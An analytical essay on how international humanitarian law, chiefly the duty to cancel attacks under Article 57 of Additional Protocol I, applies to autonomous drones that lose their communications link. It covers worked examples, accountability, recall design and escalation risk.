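The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. It also protects soldiers who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. According to the ICRC's summary, attackers must also respect proportionality and take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including checking that the target is military and choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm.

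Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions attackers must take. One is a particular problem for a drone cut off from its operator, because it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts much of what Article 57 requires. Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* collects official US statements on the protocol. In 2009 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote that parts of the article accurately state a fundamental principle of the law of war, including the requirement to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air.

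U.S. officials have been more cautious about the duty to cancel. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the protocol, they wanted this duty to apply only to commanders with the authority to call off an attack. They feared that otherwise soldiers on trial for refusing to fight could claim they had expected too much civilian harm. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that calling off an attack because of new information doesn't necessarily mean the attack would have been unlawful.

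Since a 2023 update, the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual has described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A drone that attacks whenever its software finds a match might not meet this standard if the match is weak evidence, as it can be on a road with many civilian trucks.

#### Who can cancel the attack

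When a drone has no communications link, its operator can't see that the facts have changed, and a commander who learns of the change some other way can't call off the attack. Only the drone's own software can still stop it. The software could break off the attack if it detected, for example, raised hands or a red cross on a roof.

Some lawyers argue that the rules on precautions require a certain analysis but don't require a person to do it. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, defends autonomous weapons on different grounds, arguing that the principle of distinction binds the people who attack and not their equipment. On this view, a weapon isn't an agent and makes no choices. After deployment it only executes a process, much as a guided missile follows its programming.

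This argument keeps responsibility with people, but it also means the drone can't take over the duty to cancel. At most, it can apply conditions that someone wrote beforehand. For a drone without a link, the duty therefore has no effect unless it shapes what the commander does before launch.

On a narrow reading, close to the one the Joint Chiefs wanted, the duty applies only to people who can still stop the attack. Once the link fails, nobody can, so a commander breaks no rule if a bus arrives later. Wood cites a legal principle that supports part of this reading. Under it, courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available when they planned, authorized or carried out the attack, which is why the legal standard is lower for a pilot than for a soldier standing in the enemy's trench.

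On a stricter reading, a commander who expects jamming knows before launch that nobody will be able to cancel the attack, so feasible precautions should include a shorter time limit, an emptier area or a different weapon. This reading is more convincing, because otherwise attackers could escape the duty to cancel attacks by choosing weapons they can't stop. It still doesn't ban drones that operate without a communications link, since sometimes every feasible alternative would be worse for civilians.

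#### A drone or a bomb

Wood gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and enough military value to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed autonomous drone would kill the soldiers, but would also mistake three to five civilians for fighters, perhaps because a broom looks like a rifle. Wood argues that using the drone would be lawful, and that the duty to minimize civilian harm would normally require the attacker to choose it over the bomb.

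This is a good answer to the claim that any weapon that mistakes civilians for soldiers must be illegal. But the commander in the example has already found a military target, and the drone searches only inside it. The protocol treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective. "The headquarters on that street" is clearly a specific objective, while "any military truck that may turn up on this road" is much less clearly one. If the drone picks a farmer's truck, there may be no military target nearby.

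Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could pose grave risks, and that commanders must ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for each mission. His argument therefore rules out a blanket objection to autonomous weapons but leaves open whether a particular order to use one is good enough.

### One order in two places

Suppose a commander gives the same order in two places. A drone may search a marked area for 30 minutes and attack one target of a stated type, and it must stop if it finds none. Jamming cuts the link a minute after launch. The first target is an enemy warship in a patch of sea closed to civilian shipping, and the second is a military truck on a 10 km stretch of road that civilians also use.

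At sea, the commander's information stays accurate for a long time. Wood notes that a weapon could not reasonably confuse a warship with a civilian vessel, and an enemy frigate will almost certainly still be an enemy frigate half an hour later. A fishing boat might ignore the closure, but the drone isn't searching for fishing boats. A neutral country's warship would be a more serious problem, so the order would need to describe the enemy's ships precisely enough to exclude it.

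On the road, the information goes out of date within seconds. Suppose the truck has parked at the roadside and 200 civilian vehicles an hour drive past at 60 km/h. On average there are 200/60, or about 3.3, civilian vehicles on each kilometer of road, and 0.33 within 50 meters of the truck in either direction. If the vehicles arrive independently, the probability that at least one is that close when the drone hits is:

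1 − e^(−0.33) ≈ 28%

A commander can estimate this risk before launch and might accept it to destroy a truck full of ammunition. But the 28 percent covers both an empty van and a bus with 40 passengers, and the commander can't know before launch which, if either, will be on the road. At 60 km/h the bus would cross the 100-meter stretch in six seconds, so an operator who saw it could wait. A drone acting alone could wait only if someone had foreseen the problem and its software could recognize it.

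Other facts can change too, and each limit in the order contains only some of them:

| What changes after launch | Warship in a closed sea area | Truck on a shared road | What contains the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians come close | Rare if ships respect the closure | Happens within seconds | An emptier area; a shorter time limit hardly helps on the road |
| The crew surrenders | They lower the flag or call on an open radio channel | They get out and raise their hands | Software that can detect the signal and stop |
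| Friendly troops capture the target | Unlikely within 30 minutes | Quite possible near the front | A short time limit and an area away from friendly troops |
| A ceasefire starts | Possible | Possible | A time limit that ends first |

Cutting the time limit from 30 minutes to five would shorten by five-sixths the period in which the drone could violate a surprise ceasefire, but it would do almost nothing about the bus. A limit of one strike stops the drone from repeating a mistake but doesn't prevent the first one.

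Surrender is a difficult case even at sea. Wood points out that the law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and doesn't expect attackers to infer an intention nobody has expressed. Machines can recognize some of the accepted gestures, and the makers of certain South Korean sentry guns reportedly claimed this ability years ago. But suppose the warship's captain surrenders by radio. The message reaches the drone's commander, who can't pass it on to the drone. Commanders usually defend this kind of mistake by saying they didn't know about the surrender, but this commander knows and can't stop the attack. The same can happen with a torpedo, though usually for a much shorter time.

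In Deveraux's example, drones watch an enemy supply route and attack if they see three or more vehicles or a bulk fuel carrier, and they may continue when communications fail. That could be reasonable on a road only the army uses, but on a road shared with civilians, a civilian fuel tanker might meet the criteria unless the software can tell it from a military one. Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, which would rule out many trucks as targets. But he would leave most limits to commanders, because broad bans would make the weapons less useful.

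Some advocates of human control accept that less of it can be enough in a simple environment. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reject a single rule for all weapons. They think milder forms of control may be enough for some defensive weapons and in some very limited environments, but they contrast these with weapons that pick targets in populated areas. The closed sea area might be limited enough for milder control, but the shared road probably wouldn't be.

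### Recall, knowledge and evidence

A commander who loses the link also can't recall the drone. A time limit eventually stops it, but not when the commander wants it to. If the drone can't finish within its limits or get new guidance, the U.S. directive requires it only to terminate the engagement, not to self-destruct or return to base as Deveraux believes. The commander's order should therefore specify what the drone does next.

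The commander may also never find out what the drone hit. Deveraux accepts that attacks could happen without anyone knowing, and suggests sending surveillance aircraft to check afterward. Until someone checks, headquarters can't tell whether the drone was faulty. But the aircraft may arrive hours later, when the target's wreck is gone or too badly burned to identify.

Losing the communications link also affects later launches, because a unit may be slow to discover errors. If it launches 20 drones a day and takes three days to discover that their software attacks ambulances, it could launch 60 before stopping. With a working link, an operator might notice on the first flight.

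Supporters of judgment before launch insist that people remain accountable. Wood attributes any unlawful attack to the person who chose to use the weapon. The CNAS principles require an investigation of any unintended attack on noncombatants and require commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is malfunctioning. Neither rule has much effect if commanders receive no evidence.

After investigators establish that a drone hit the wrong vehicle, they still have to find out why. The software may have misidentified the vehicle, false satellite signals may have sent the drone to the wrong place, or the commander may have approved too large an area. Different people may be responsible in each case. The drone's video could help show what happened, but a single-use drone that can't transmit may destroy the only copy when it explodes. The other side may know more than the attacker, as in Zaporizhzhia,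 where Ukrainian investigators used computers from the wreckage to learn how Russian drones worked.

The United States (2019) argued in a paper for the UN talks that new technology could make it easier to investigate and report incidents. That's plausible for a drone that keeps good records and can send them or return with them. A second drone could film the strike and fly back, or the first could drop a small recorder before impact. Commanders could also save the exact order and software version at launch, so investigators would at least know what the drone was supposed to do.

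Deveraux recommends a database of mishaps like the one the military uses for aviation safety, and investigators who understand the technology. He wouldn't automatically punish a commander for a mistake. That seems fair if the commander planned carefully, but it makes good records more important, because investigators must tell bad luck from negligence.

### Escalation

A weapon that nobody can recall could make a crisis worse. Suppose a country launches a drone at noon with a 30-minute limit, then agrees to a ceasefire at 12:05. The drone could still sink an enemy ship at 12:20. The other side would have to decide whether this was an accident or a betrayal, and the attacker might not be able to help, since it may not know that its drone hit anything.

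The directive's time limit partly addresses this worry. The United States mentioned a negotiated ceasefire when it discussed that limit in its 2018 paper. If leaders know when every drone's permission runs out, they can set the ceasefire for 12:30 or warn the other side that one more attack is possible. This works only if headquarters has tracked every launch, and it works better when the limits are minutes rather than hours. It works badly if the two governments barely trust each other or a drone hits a third country's ship.

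Governments have also managed crises with other weapons they couldn't recall, such as torpedoes and ballistic missiles. But most missiles go to a place someone chose, so the government at least knows what it tried to hit. If a drone chooses among moving targets, the government can't be sure when it will strike or whom it will hit.

Engineers could make recall harder to jam, because a command to stop needs far less data than video or even a snapshot and can be sent more slowly. The low-data-rate link planned for CODE carried up to 50 kilobits per second. A coded stop command of 100 bits could be sent at 10 bits per second, which would take ten seconds. At that rate and the same transmitter power, a suitable receiver could tolerate up to roughly 5,000 times more jamming. The code would have to be hard to forge, because otherwise the enemy could use it to recall the drones.

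A stop command still fails if the jamming is strong enough, and the drone then continues its attack. Designers could instead make the drone stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. It would then fail safely, but an enemy could prevent the attack with a jammer, which brings back the military disadvantage of holding fire.

Drones that stop working when jammed can also create escalation risks. A government that expects to lose its drones this way might strike before the jamming starts or use larger weapons. The CNAS warning about commanders turning to less precise weapons applies here too. How these risks compare with those of an attack that no one can stop probably depends on whether a war has already begun. In the middle of a major naval war, one more attack on a warship may change little. During a standoff in which neither side has fired, the same attack could start the war,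 so a commander has much more reason to make sure a person can stop it.
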